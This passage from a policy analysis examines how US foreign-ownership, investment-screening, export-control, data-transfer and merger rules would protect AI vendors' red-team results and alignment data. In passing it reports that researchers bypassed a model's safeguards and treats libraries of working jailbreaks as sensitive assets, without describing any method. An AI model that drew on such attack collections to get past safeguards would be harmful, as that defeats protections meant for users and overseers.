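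The Pentagon had some reason for caution. During the 1991 Gulf War, American agents persuaded Thomson to give them sensitive information about the anti-aircraft systems it had made for Iraq. A company that gave up one customer's secrets under pressure from a foreign government might give up another's. Verstein also suggests that Thomson may have outbid everyone else because it planned to share American military secrets with France. If so, part of the $65 million reflected the value of access that a proxy agreement would have blocked.

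## Extending FOCI rules to unclassified contracts

In December 2019 Congress told the Defense Department to check companies with unclassified contracts for foreign owners as well. Section 847 of the 2020 defence authorization act requires companies with defence contracts worth more than $5 million to tell DCSA who ultimately owns them and whether they are under FOCI, but almost seven years later contractors still do not have to comply.

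The law takes effect through contract clauses, and the Department of Defense originally planned to finish the necessary procurement rule in 2021, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*. The department first wrote internal procedures in *DoD Instruction 5205.87* (2024), but Holland & Knight (2025) noted that it could not enforce them on contractors without a clause. It proposed the clause on May 7, 2026, and received 36 comments. Covington expected a final rule later that year, but the department does not appear to have issued one by early December, so the terms could still change.

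### A broader test

Under the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026), a company without a clearance is under FOCI if a foreign party's power over it could endanger national security, expose "sensitive data, systems, or processes", or harm the company's work on the contract. These criteria replace the usual focus on classified information.

The proposed rule does not define sensitive data, but the Instruction's examples include personal data and controlled unclassified information (unclassified material that the government restricts). A contractor's red-team results for a model the military uses would probably qualify. Results from its tests for a private developer might not, unless their exposure endangered national security.

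DCSA's web page *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847* describes the law as aimed at contracts with a higher risk of conflicts of interest. That is misleading, because the law's test requires a foreign party, so a conflict of interest created by an American buyer would not count.

The rule uses the securities law definition of a beneficial owner, which depends on the power to vote or sell shares. A foreign investor who puts money into a venture fund but leaves all decisions to the fund's manager may therefore not be a beneficial owner. The company might still have to report that investor's stake on its SF 328.

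### From bid to award

Suppose an American red-teaming firm with no clearance and a large German shareholder bids for a $12 million unclassified Army contract. Before bidding, it must submit its SF 328 and contact details for its foreign beneficial owners through DCSA's online National Industrial Security System (NISS). By bidding, it affirms that the information is current, accurate and complete.

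If the firm is a serious contender, the Army asks DCSA to review it. The Instruction gives DCSA 25 working days to report any warning signs and propose a remedy. DCSA can reuse a review from the previous 12 months if the firm's ownership has not changed.

The Army then decides what to do. In the classified programme DCSA itself grants the clearance, but here it only supplies information about the risk. If the Army concludes that no measures could deal with the risk, it cannot award the contract. If measures could work, the firm must agree to them when it receives the contract and put them in place, not just plan them, within 90 calendar days. The firm may start work before the measures are finished.

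The Instruction is inconsistent about this deadline. It gives the firm 90 calendar days but gives DCSA 90 working days, or about 18 weeks, to complete the final measures with the firm. DCSA could meet its deadline and still leave the firm about five weeks late.

The proposed rule does not specify what mitigation would involve for unclassified work, and the Instruction takes its definition of mitigation measures from the rules for classified contracts. The standard FOCI agreements don't fit this firm well. For example, they require outside directors to have clearances as high as the company's, but this firm has no clearance.

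The measures may also end too early. Under the Instruction, DCSA terminates them once all the firm's covered contracts are complete. The firm could still have copies of its red-team results then, and its testers would remember which attacks worked. Unless the Army's contract required deletion and continued confidentiality, little would stop the German shareholder from asking for that information.

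### A sale during the contract

The proposed clause has several deadlines for contractors whose ownership changes after they win the work:

| Event | Deadline | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| It finds that a change may put it or a subcontractor under FOCI | 3 business days | Report the owner's name, relevant details and any known protective steps |
| DCSA tells it that its ownership poses a risk | 10 business days | Start a plan and confirm that it will follow DCSA's recommendations |
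| A risk comes to light during the contract | 90 calendar days | Finish putting the protective measures in place |
| The department is about to modify or renew the contract | Before it does so | Check and update the SF 328 |

A cleared contractor has to tell DCSA when it enters talks that may lead to foreign ownership. The proposed clause gives a company only three days to report "changes", but those three days seem to start only once a sale has closed. If DCSA then took 25 working days to identify the risk and the company took its full 90 days to deal with it, the new owner could have the company for more than four months before the protections were complete, far longer than it takes to copy a set of files.

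The main penalty is losing business. A company without an "eligible" status in NISS could not win a covered contract above $5 million, and the department could not modify or extend one the company already had. Main contractors could not give it a subcontract above $5 million either. The laws behind the rule carry no civil or criminal penalties, though lying on the SF 328 is already a crime. The clause sets no specific consequence for missing the 90-day deadline, but the department could presumably end the contract, since the Instruction mentions ending contracts over FOCI as a possibility.

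### The commercial exemption

Many AI vendors could be exempt from the rule because it normally excludes commercial products and services. Roughly, procurement law treats a service as commercial if companies sell that type of service competitively and in quantity on the open market. Data labelling and model testing could often qualify.

A senior official could still apply the rule to a commercial contract above $5 million after deciding that sensitive data, systems or processes made it a risk. The department has not named this official. The proposed rule refers to one "designated senior DoD official", while the Instruction delegates the decision to the heads of the department's components. If each head decides separately, the Army and the Navy could treat the same vendor differently. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reported that lawyers and procurement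 groups found the exemption unclear.

Such a broad exemption is hard to reconcile with the department's reasoning. The department argues that the risk comes from a company's ownership and "not necessarily what is being procured". A hostile owner would be just as dangerous if the department bought the vendor's work through commercial procedures. But Congress wrote the exemption into section 847, so the department cannot simply drop it.

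### Three AI suppliers

A data-labelling firm's $20 million defence contract would be well above the threshold. The firm would have to disclose its owners and obtain eligible status if the department bought its work through non-commercial procedures. Under commercial procedures, it would be exempt unless the official intervened. The case for intervening would be strong if the firm labelled surveillance footage, and weaker if it rated a chatbot's answers about travel expenses.

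The size of each order could also matter if the $20 million is a ceiling and the department buys labelling in batches of $2 million. CODSIA (2026), a council of eight industry associations, complained that the proposal leaves unclear how the threshold applies to this kind of contract. Even if the rule covers the firm, mitigation would mainly protect the government's data and contract, so an AI developer with alignment data on the firm's servers could not assume that the measures protected that data too.

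The main contractor has to pass the clause down only in subcontracts above $5 million, so it would not cover a red-teaming subcontractor with a $2 million contract, even if the main contract is worth $100 million. If the subcontractor told the main contractor about a foreign buyer, the main contractor might have to report it to DCSA, but the clause would not require the subcontractor to tell anyone. This is a serious gap for AI testing, because a small contract can produce a very dangerous collection of attacks.

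Congress may close this gap. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorization bill would lower the threshold to $500,000. The rules would then cover the subcontractor unless its work counted as commercial. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in early December, so the threshold remained $5 million.

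The rule does not cover an evaluator paid only by AI developers, no matter who buys the evaluator or how sensitive its files are. If a developer sells the evaluated model to the military, that sale would not by itself make the evaluator a defence subcontractor. The Instruction also covers grants and research agreements above $5 million, so a defence research grant could bring the evaluator under it. The proposed procurement rule applies only to contracts.

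### Estimates of size and cost

The department estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 companies, of which 21,511 would be small businesses. It started with 3,774 companies, the average number that won non-commercial awards above $5 million in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. It then assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per winner, and multiplied the three numbers.

That calculation doesn't match the assumptions. Two bidders per award would mean 7,548 bidders, and five subcontractors for each winner would add 18,870 companies, for a total of 26,418. If every bidder had five subcontractors, the total would be 45,288. The estimate also assumes that every subcontract is large enough to count and that no company works for several contractors, so the real number could be much lower.

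Pillsbury, a law firm, calls the change "a nearly 20-fold expansion". Many of the companies covered might face only a review of their paperwork. Dechert's *The Pentagon Enters Its Mitigation Era* notes that the proposal does not estimate how many would need mitigation.

The department's cost estimate looks very small because it leaves out the cost of mitigation. The department expects bidders to spend a combined $168,534 a year checking their information, at about ten minutes per bid, and separately counts about $8.1 million for the form and the online system. Paying three proxy holders could cost a single company nearly as much each year as those checks would cost all bidders combined. A company doing unclassified work may need something much cheaper than a proxy agreement, but nobody can estimate the total cost until DCSA explains what it would require.

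### The case for the rule and the objections

The department argues mainly that foreign adversaries have used ownership and influence to get sensitive information and technology through unclassified contracts. The proposal includes no cases or figures to show how often this has happened. The department also says disclosure would give it an "unprecedented level of visibility" into who owns its suppliers.

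The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes some cases in its public comment, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2026). In 2015 the Chinese group Fosun bought Wright USA, an insurer that handled claims for much of the US intelligence community. According to FDD, Fosun gained access to critical information before a government investigation led to the deal's cancellation. In 2018 the Air Force cancelled a $420 million contract for bomb components because of the supplier's ties to a sanctioned Russian businessman.

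The Wright case resembles what an AI developer might fear, because the buyer acquired a commercial firm with sensitive files. But the proposed rule would have covered Wright only if it had a large enough defence contract and either the work was not commercial or an official had overridden the exemption for commercial work. FDD wants the department to include commercial purchases and to consider screening much smaller contracts. The department could already act against a supplier with worrying owners, as the Air Force case shows, though checking the owners before the award might have avoided the cancellation.

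CODSIA supports the rule's aim but raised 13 concerns about how it would work. Its members would bear much of the cost. PSC, one of CODSIA's eight associations, made similar points in a separate comment. Their strongest objection is that if DCSA fell behind, the department could be unable to extend a contract with a supplier that had done nothing wrong. DCSA says it has the resources it needs, but it was already behind on its inspections of cleared contractors. DLA Piper (2026) warned that the requirements could disrupt sales of companies as well as procurement.

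CODSIA also argued that the three-day and ten-day deadlines may be unrealistic, because a company may need to find out what an investor has bought and then get other investors to agree to a remedy. Main contractors would have to ensure that their subcontractors stayed eligible, although they generally cannot see another company's FOCI information in NISS. CODSIA wants main contractors to be allowed to rely on what subcontractors tell them unless they know it is wrong. That is reasonable for a main contractor, but DCSA would then depend on the subcontractor's honesty.

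CODSIA is also concerned about who sees the forms. It said some agencies had asked contractors for their SF 328s directly during procurement. It wants companies to send these details only to DCSA, and main contractors to be told only whether a subcontractor is eligible. An AI vendor would have good reason to want this, because its form could reveal its investors, foreign customers and sources of income to a main contractor that also competes with it.

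To avoid delays, CODSIA proposed letting a contract go ahead if the company had filed complete information on time, unless DCSA had found a risk that could not be mitigated. This would protect suppliers from slow reviews, but it would also let a company with a dangerous owner start work before DCSA had reviewed it. The department could reduce that danger by withholding sensitive data until the review was complete, although a red-teaming firm might then have very little to test.

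## Government review of foreign purchases and data transfers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a foreign company's purchase of any American business, even one that has never worked for the government. It could therefore review the sale of an evaluator whose only customers are AI developers. The FOCI rules would not cover that sale, even if the Defense Department extended them as proposed. Export controls on technology and a 2025 Justice Department rule on personal data can also limit what a foreign owner receives.

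CFIUS considers only national security, so it would not act just because a buyer might learn a developer's business plans. But it takes a broad view of security, and says it considers whether a company's products could expose security weaknesses, whether the field has few alternative suppliers, and whether the company has data about other businesses that matter to national security. A firm that holds working attacks on several developers' models would probably raise the first and third concerns.

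### Control and smaller stakes

Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, a foreign investor controls a company if it has the power to decide important matters there, even if it never uses that power. The definition lists ten kinds of decision. They include the company's policies on non-public technical information and the hiring and firing of employees with access to sensitive technology, which are the powers an AI vendor's customers would worry about most. The rights that come with the shares can matter more than the percentage, as in these examples from the regulation:

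| Foreign stake | Other terms | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | The investor can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | The investor has vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent | The investor appoints one of seven directors and has standard minority protections | No |
| 50 percent, split equally among five investors | The five have an informal arrangement to act together | Yes, jointly |

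The 13 percent investor's director would still hear at board meetings which customers were ordering what. Proskauer's *Treasury Issues Final CFIUS Rules Implementing FIRRMA* explains that CFIUS could generally review only investments that gave control until a 2018 law widened its powers. Under the rules on GovInfo, it can now also review some smaller stakes, but only if the investor gains access to certain information, rights in the company or a part in its substantive decisions, and the company is involved with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

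Critical infrastructure means things like pipelines and telecoms networks, so few AI vendors would count. Sensitive personal data usually means identifiable records of certain kinds, such as health or financial data, on more than one million people. FindLaw reproduces the example of a credit reporting agency. A vendor that labels medical conversations from a popular chatbot might hold records on that many people. Its files on its annotators would almost certainly cover too few people, since even Anthropic's feedback platforms had far fewer than one million users.

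The remaining category, critical technologies, depends mostly on existing export controls, and it includes companies that test such technology as well as those that make it. CFIUS's power to review a minority stake in an evaluator may therefore depend on the export status of the models the evaluator tests.

### Export controls on the three kinds of material

For a short time, evaluators of the largest models seemed likely to qualify. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to GAO, added a control on the weights of the most advanced models. The new entry on the export list, 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 Commerce announced that it was rescinding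 the rule.

The rule then stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months. Commerce formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chips and remote access to computing power instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal of entry 4E091, so the export list no longer has an entry for model weights. An evaluator therefore does not become a critical-technology business just by testing a frontier model.

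Commerce can still require a licence for particular users or uses, and it can do so in a private letter to one company. On June 12, 2026, it used such a letter to make Anthropic deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. These letters usually concern specific customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce later withdrew the letter. According to DW, Anthropic had by then agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

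Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether Commerce had the authority to restrict ordinary use of the models, because people who prompt a model never see its weights. Handing over the weights is probably a "release" of technology, which can count as an export even inside the United States. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case for stopping a vendor from giving a foreign owner a copy of the weights than for cutting off the owner's access through an interface.

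The export rules don't cover red-team results unless their content is controlled for some other reason. If a model gave working instructions for producing a controlled chemical, the transcript could count as controlled technology even though a model wrote the instructions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some individual outputs might qualify this way. A prompt that only gets past a model's refusals probably would not count as controlled technology.

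The June letter followed a red-team finding. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In response, Commerce's letter restricted the models but not the method the researchers had found.

Alignment data is not on the list either. Ratings and grading rules help a developer build a model, but the model itself is not listed.

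Whether a transfer needs a licence can still depend on the buyer. The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign companies that often need a licence to receive even ordinary American technology. In September 2025 it extended those restrictions to many of the companies' affiliates but soon suspended the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary may be able to receive a vendor's alignment data without the licence its parent would need.

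### Filing and review

Suppose the German software company from the earlier examples buys all of a red-teaming firm that works only for private developers. The purchase gives the German company control, so CFIUS can review the deal whatever the firm holds. But the companies probably don't have to notify CFIUS. Notification is compulsory mainly when the investor would need an export licence for the firm's critical technology, or when a foreign government has a large interest in the investor and the firm falls into one of the three sensitive categories.

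The companies can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS can then clear the deal or ask for a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 more days. If CFIUS finds a risk that conditions cannot resolve, it can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide.

Companies that need more time often withdraw their notice and file again. Companies withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the government normally cannot reopen it unless the companies gave false information or seriously broke an agreement.

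The red-teaming firm's customers might not hear about any of this. CFIUS must keep a filing and its existence confidential, and it has no duty to ask customers whether a sale would endanger their material. A developer that learns of the sale can send CFIUS a tip.

A tip could matter because CFIUS rarely pursues deals that the parties haven't reported to it. It can review such a deal even after closing, but in 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90 and requested filings for nine. It could easily miss the sale of a small vendor.

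CFIUS can review a sale out of bankruptcy, but only if what the buyer gets amounts to a business. A foreign company that buys only a dataset, or hires the testers without buying the firm, is probably outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

### Conditions, monitoring and penalties

CFIUS clears most deals without conditions. It adopted conditions for 25 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, or about 12 percent, and cleared 15 under formal agreements. The President prohibited two purchases. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that CFIUS effectively blocked more deals than in the year before, possibly because companies filed more sensitive ones.

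Several of the conditions CFIUS used in 2025 would suit an AI vendor. CFIUS can forbid the company to share trade secrets or technical information with its owner, require separate computer networks, or place a government-approved director on the board. It can also require a proxy agreement or voting trust like those in the FOCI system. But when CFIUS requires continuity of supply, it does so for the US government, so the condition would not help a developer whose vendor dropped it as a customer after the sale.

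At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, enough to cover at most about one in six of them. They made 79 visits in 2024, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. Gaps in government funding, which paused deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total, may explain part of the drop. Monitors can also use audits and company reports, so visits are only a rough measure of supervision.

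CFIUS imposed five penalties in 2024. Its account of 2025 compliance mentions two formal findings that companies had missed a mandatory filing, but no fines. A company that breaks an agreement with CFIUS can be fined up to $5 million per violation, or up to the value of the deal if that is greater. The fixed amount was $250,000 until December 2024.

In August 2024 the Treasury Department disclosed that CFIUS had fined T-Mobile $60 million, its largest penalty up to then. T-Mobile, controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, had signed a security agreement in 2018 to get approval for its merger with Sprint. In 2020 and 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS concluded that the delays had hampered its efforts to investigate and limit the harm.

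T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger, which it said affected information from a small number of law-enforcement requests. It also said the data never left the law-enforcement community. The case shows that CFIUS will punish a company for poor security and late reports even without evidence that the foreign owner saw anything. The $60 million penalty was less than 0.1 percent of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue, but the same penalty could bankrupt a small testing firm and leave its customers without a supplier.

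### Fewer open-ended conditions

In its February 2025 America First Investment Policy, the White House called for an end to complex, open-ended agreements for investments from adversary countries. It said conditions should generally be concrete steps that companies can finish within a set time. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that several measures of CFIUS's use of conditions fell in 2025. The report describes the drop in agreements as consistent with the policy, but attributes part of the overall decline to the funding gaps. CFIUS also ended 23 existing agreements that year.

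It still imposes lasting conditions, though. Those it adopted in 2025 included separate networks, annual reports and independent audits, none of which has a natural end point. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government took a "golden share" that gave it lasting vetoes over some of U.S. Steel's decisions.

The policy could still affect the sale of an AI vendor. A vendor can finish deleting customers' old files before a sale, but it would have to keep the new owner away from new red-team results for as long as that owner holds the shares. If CFIUS applies the policy strictly, a buyer from an adversary country may be more likely to be refused than to be approved with a long-term firewall, and a refusal would protect customers better.

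Allied buyers may get quicker approval. According to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the government expects to introduce a fast track in 2027 for investors it has vetted in advance. CFIUS can learn about the buyer from this vetting, but not what a particular vendor has on its servers.

### TikTok's data-separation plan

The TikTok case was the longest and most expensive attempt to keep a foreign owner from accessing an American business's data. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without notifying CFIUS and merged it into TikTok the following year. CFIUS opened a review in 2019, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business.

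ByteDance challenged the order and proposed a firewall called Project Texas. A separate subsidiary with government-approved directors would hold American users' data. The American software company Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's code. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion carrying out the plan. In December 2022, while this work was under way, ByteDance admitted that employees had improperly obtained journalists' TikTok data while trying to find the source of leaks.

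The government never accepted the plan. The Justice Department told a federal appeals court that TikTok's code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. The department argued that the government could neither trust ByteDance to comply nor reliably catch violations. In 2024, Congress passed a law barring TikTok from American app stores unless ByteDance gave up control of it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

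A year later, ByteDance transferred control of American users' data to a new joint venture and kept a 19.9 percent stake in the venture. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX took 15 percent each. ByteDance kept the advertising and e-commerce businesses. The venture still depended on ByteDance's recommendation algorithm, which it licensed and was to retrain on American data.

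An AI vendor might be easier to separate from its owner, because the vendor can usually run tests and collect ratings without the owner's software. But eight years passed between ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly and the restructuring, and ByteDance could access American data for much of that time. A buyer could copy a vendor's files within minutes, so a firewall would have to be in place before the sale closed.

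### The Justice Department's data rule

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025; 28 CFR part 202) took effect in April 2025. It applies without a case-by-case review, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a sale. It names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. It also covers companies at least half-owned by parties tied to those countries, and most people who live there.

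According to the text on CustomsMobile, the rule applies when such a party gets access to covered data through data brokerage, a vendor agreement, an employment agreement or an investment agreement. Data brokerage includes selling or licensing data, and the rule prohibits it. It generally allows the other three if the American company follows federal security requirements. For most data, the rule applies only above a threshold, counted over twelve months:

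| Type of data about Americans | More than | Possible use in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | Testing a model that interprets DNA |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Recordings or face images that can identify someone |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | Training a navigation assistant |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people | Medical records for checking a model's diagnoses |
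| Certain combinations of personal identifiers | 100,000 people | Chat logs that link names to device or account numbers |

The rule covers any amount of government-related data, such as the locations of certain sensitive sites. It also covers data that has been anonymised or encrypted.

Suppose an American vendor pays freelancers in China to label medical records from 20,000 Americans. The rule covers this arrangement, and the security requirements are meant to stop the freelancers from seeing data that could identify anyone. The vendor would have to disguise the records thoroughly or send the work elsewhere. If the freelancers instead rated answers to invented medical questions, the rule would not apply, because the data would not be about real people.

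The rule does not cover most alignment data and red-team results because it excludes data that does not relate to an individual, even if the data is a trade secret. A Chinese company could buy a vendor's grading rules or its library of successful attacks without breaking the rule, provided the files contained no covered personal data.

The German company is not tied to a country of concern, so the rule would not stop it from buying the vendor. If it bought only a covered dataset, the American seller would have to require it by contract not to pass the data on to parties in countries of concern, and would have to report any breach it learned about. That requirement would not restrict the German company's own use of the data.

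## When the buyer is a domestic rival or a company the vendor tests

An American AI developer can buy the vendor that tests its competitors' models without review by CFIUS, which deals only with foreign investors. Merger law may still stop the developer from using its competitors' secrets, and federal procurement rules may stop the vendor from evaluating its new owner's products in government work. Financial auditing rules are stricter and limit who can own an auditor. Firms that audit AI systems have no comparable ownership limits, although demand for their work is growing quickly.

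### Firewalls in two merger cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, which forbids purchases that may substantially reduce competition. Most cases involve competitors that want to merge, but the FTC sometimes objects when a company would own both a supplier and one of that supplier's customers. The combined company could learn what the supplier's other customers are planning, or serve them badly. The FTC often settles these cases with a consent order, which lets the purchase go ahead under conditions. If a company breaks the order, a court can fine it more than $50,000 per violation per day.

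Broadcom's 2017 purchase of Brocade raised almost the same problem that an AI vendor's customers would face. Brocade and Cisco were the only two makers of fibre channel switches, which move data between servers and storage in data centres. Broadcom designed custom chips with both of them, so it knew a lot about Cisco's products. Its $5.9 billion deal for Brocade would make it Cisco's only competitor in that market. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* warned that Broadcom could use Cisco's information to weaken Cisco, or that the two companies might find it easier to coordinate, either of which could have raised prices.

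The FTC allowed the purchase but made Broadcom put a firewall around the group that designed Cisco's chips. The FTC's *Decision and Order* set these main conditions:

- The group works in a separate building or, if none is available, in a separate secure section.
- Only authorised employees can use its computer system, and each of them signs a confidentiality agreement.
- Broadcom can use Cisco's information only to design, make and sell chips for Cisco.
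- Anyone who has seen the information and leaves the group must wait 12 months before working on Brocade's competing products.
- A monitor chosen by the FTC, with access to Broadcom's staff and records, checks compliance for five years at Broadcom's expense.

The order's definition of confidential information went beyond files to include forecasts, product plans and customers' expected needs. Scale AI's customers reportedly feared Meta would learn this kind of information. The order also incorporated Cisco's existing confidentiality agreements with Broadcom. If Broadcom broke one, the FTC could act, so Cisco did not have to rely on suing its own supplier.

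The waiting period made an exception for the head of Broadcom's custom-chip division and for corporate officers who supervised other chips, allowing them to keep doing their usual jobs. They still could not misuse Cisco's information, but they could know about it while making decisions that affected Brocade. An AI developer that bought a vendor would probably want the same exception for its own executives, whose knowledge would worry competitors most.

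Northrop Grumman's $7.8 billion purchase of Orbital ATK in 2018 raised a second concern, interference with competitors. Northrop was one of four companies that could supply complete missile systems to the US government. Orbital was one of only two American makers of the solid rocket motors that power the missiles, as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Aviation Today (2018) quoted the FTC's warning that Northrop could withhold motors from competitors or charge them more.

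The FTC's order therefore required Northrop to supply competitors without discrimination. The Department of Defense's *Notice To Publicize Consent Order, Notify Public of DoD Compliance Officer* (2024) explains that the requirement covers quality, schedules, staff, data and investment as well as price. For a red-teaming firm, a similar condition might forbid the owner from keeping the best testers for itself or making competitors wait for testers.

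Northrop also has to keep behind firewalls what it learns about other companies' missiles when they order motors from it, and about other companies' motors when it buys them for its own missiles. A compliance officer at the Defense Department oversees the arrangement, which lasts until June 2038. The department has good reason to supervise closely because it buys the missiles, and it has the expertise to notice poor treatment of a supplier. No government agency has a similar stake in whether a private AI developer gets good training data.

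### How well merger conditions have worked

In 2017 the FTC published a review of the 89 merger orders it issued from 2006 to 2012. Its staff studied 50 of them by interviewing the companies involved, their customers and their competitors, and by collecting some sales data. The FTC judged that more than 80 percent of these 50 orders had maintained or restored competition. Only four of the 50 concerned mergers like those in the Broadcom and Northrop cases, between companies at different stages of a supply chain, and the FTC judged all four successful.

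That is encouraging but weak evidence for firewalls. Four cases are very few, and the FTC was evaluating its own work. It also asked whether competition had survived, which does not show whether anyone passed on a secret, since a customer could stay in business after losing its training methods to a competitor.

The Northrop order has had a more troubled history. In July 2019 Boeing withdrew from the competition to build the US Air Force's next nuclear missile. It argued that owning a motor supplier gave Northrop an unfair advantage, and complained that Northrop had taken too long to agree to protect Boeing's proprietary information. Northrop became the only bidder and won a $13.3 billion contract in 2020. Boeing's withdrawal does not prove that Northrop broke the order, because Boeing had its own reasons to blame a competitor and also disliked the terms of the competition.

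ExchangeMonitor's *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order mandating competition* (2022) reports that the FTC began investigating Northrop's compliance in October 2019. Nearly three years later, Northrop's chief executive was still publicly rejecting the government's concerns. The FTC does not appear to have publicly accused the company of a violation, but an investigation that long would have been little help to a customer that needed an answer before its next bid.

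Companies sometimes offer firewalls without a consent order. In 2022 the Justice Department tried to block UnitedHealth, a large health insurer, from buying Change Healthcare, which processed medical claims for competing insurers. The department argued that UnitedHealth would use those claims to learn about its competitors' plans. A federal judge rejected this argument, partly because UnitedHealth already had internal firewalls and would lose outside customers if it misused their data.

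This reasoning would help an AI developer that wanted to buy a data vendor, since misuse would cost the vendor business too. But the prospect of losing customers would deter misuse less if the developer bought the vendor mainly for its own use. Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argues that AI developers already have strong incentives to use information from their business customers to compete with those customers. Because this argument is about incentives, a court would probably want evidence about the particular buyer.

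The larger obstacle is that the FTC can demand conditions only if it can show probable harm to competition. Broadcom was buying one of two switch makers, and Orbital was one of two motor makers. Data labelling has many more suppliers, and OpenAI and Google were already using several. A court might conclude that a developer could switch to another vendor if a competitor bought its current one. Merger law offers even less protection when a developer buys the firm that tests its models, because the test results may lose credibility without any effect on the price or quality of AI.

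### Non-voting shares and shared directors

Companies usually have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large purchase and then wait 30 days, or 15 in a bankruptcy sale. The basic threshold is $133.9 million in 2026, so a buyer could acquire a small evaluator without filing. Filings are confidential, but the agencies' staff often call customers when they investigate a deal. An AI developer might therefore have more chance to object than in a CFIUS review.

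A developer could pay billions of dollars for non-voting shares without having to file this notification, because for corporations the duty depends mainly on voting securities, meaning shares that entitle their holder to help elect directors. If the shares were convertible, the developer might have to file before turning them into voting shares. Hiring a vendor's staff or taking a non-exclusive licence to its technology is not normally reportable either.

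Buying voting shares and giving the votes to somebody else is different from buying non-voting shares. Under the notification rules, it matters who would gain or lose if the shares changed value, as well as who votes them. One source told Newcomer that Meta bought voting shares in Scale and passed the votes to Alexandr Wang. If so, Meta might still have had to file. The rules also disregard steps companies take purely to avoid filing.

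A deal that avoids notification can still be unlawful. The Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares, voting or non-voting, and the agencies can challenge a deal after it closes.

A separate part of the Clayton Act generally bars the same person from being a director or board-appointed officer of two competing corporations if each has more than about $54 million in capital and reserves. There are exceptions when the competing sales are small, for example when either company's are below about $5.4 million. The agencies also apply the ban to a company that sends different employees to sit on two competitors' boards.

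This rule seldom covers the shared directors who would matter most to a vendor's customers, because a developer and its data vendor usually don't compete. One of the developer's executives can then lawfully sit on the vendor's board. Wang's two roles would break the rule only if Meta and Scale competed for enough of the same business and his job at Meta made him an officer. That competition could grow as Scale sells more AI applications, provided Meta sells similar ones. The usual remedy is for the director to resign from one of the posts, but the director would still know everything learned while holding both.

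### Conflict-of-interest rules for government contractors

Federal procurement rules deal with this problem more directly. They apply when a contractor's other business could give it an unfair advantage or make its advice unreliable. For decades these rules were in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government began rewriting in 2025. The official who awards the contract must look for significant conflicts beforehand and avoid, neutralise or reduce them.

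Whether a firewall is enough depends on the type of conflict:

| Conflict | How it might arise with an AI vendor | Would a firewall help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | The vendor sees a company's unpublished methods while testing its model for the Army, and the vendor's owner then bids against that company | Often, if it keeps the information from the people preparing the bid |
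| Impaired objectivity | The vendor evaluates a model that its owner sells | Rarely, because the vendor still gains if its owner does well |
| Biased ground rules | The vendor writes the tests that bidders must pass, and its owner is a bidder | Rarely; the usual answer is to keep the owner out of the competition |

GAO also rules on challenges to contract awards, where it has often accepted firewalls for unequal access but treated them as nearly irrelevant to impaired objectivity. In a 1995 case over a military health contract, a consulting firm that helped the Defense Department evaluate the bids had the same parent company as a subcontractor on one bidding team. GAO upheld the challenge. Separating the two businesses could stop them from sharing files, but their parent would still earn more if that team won.

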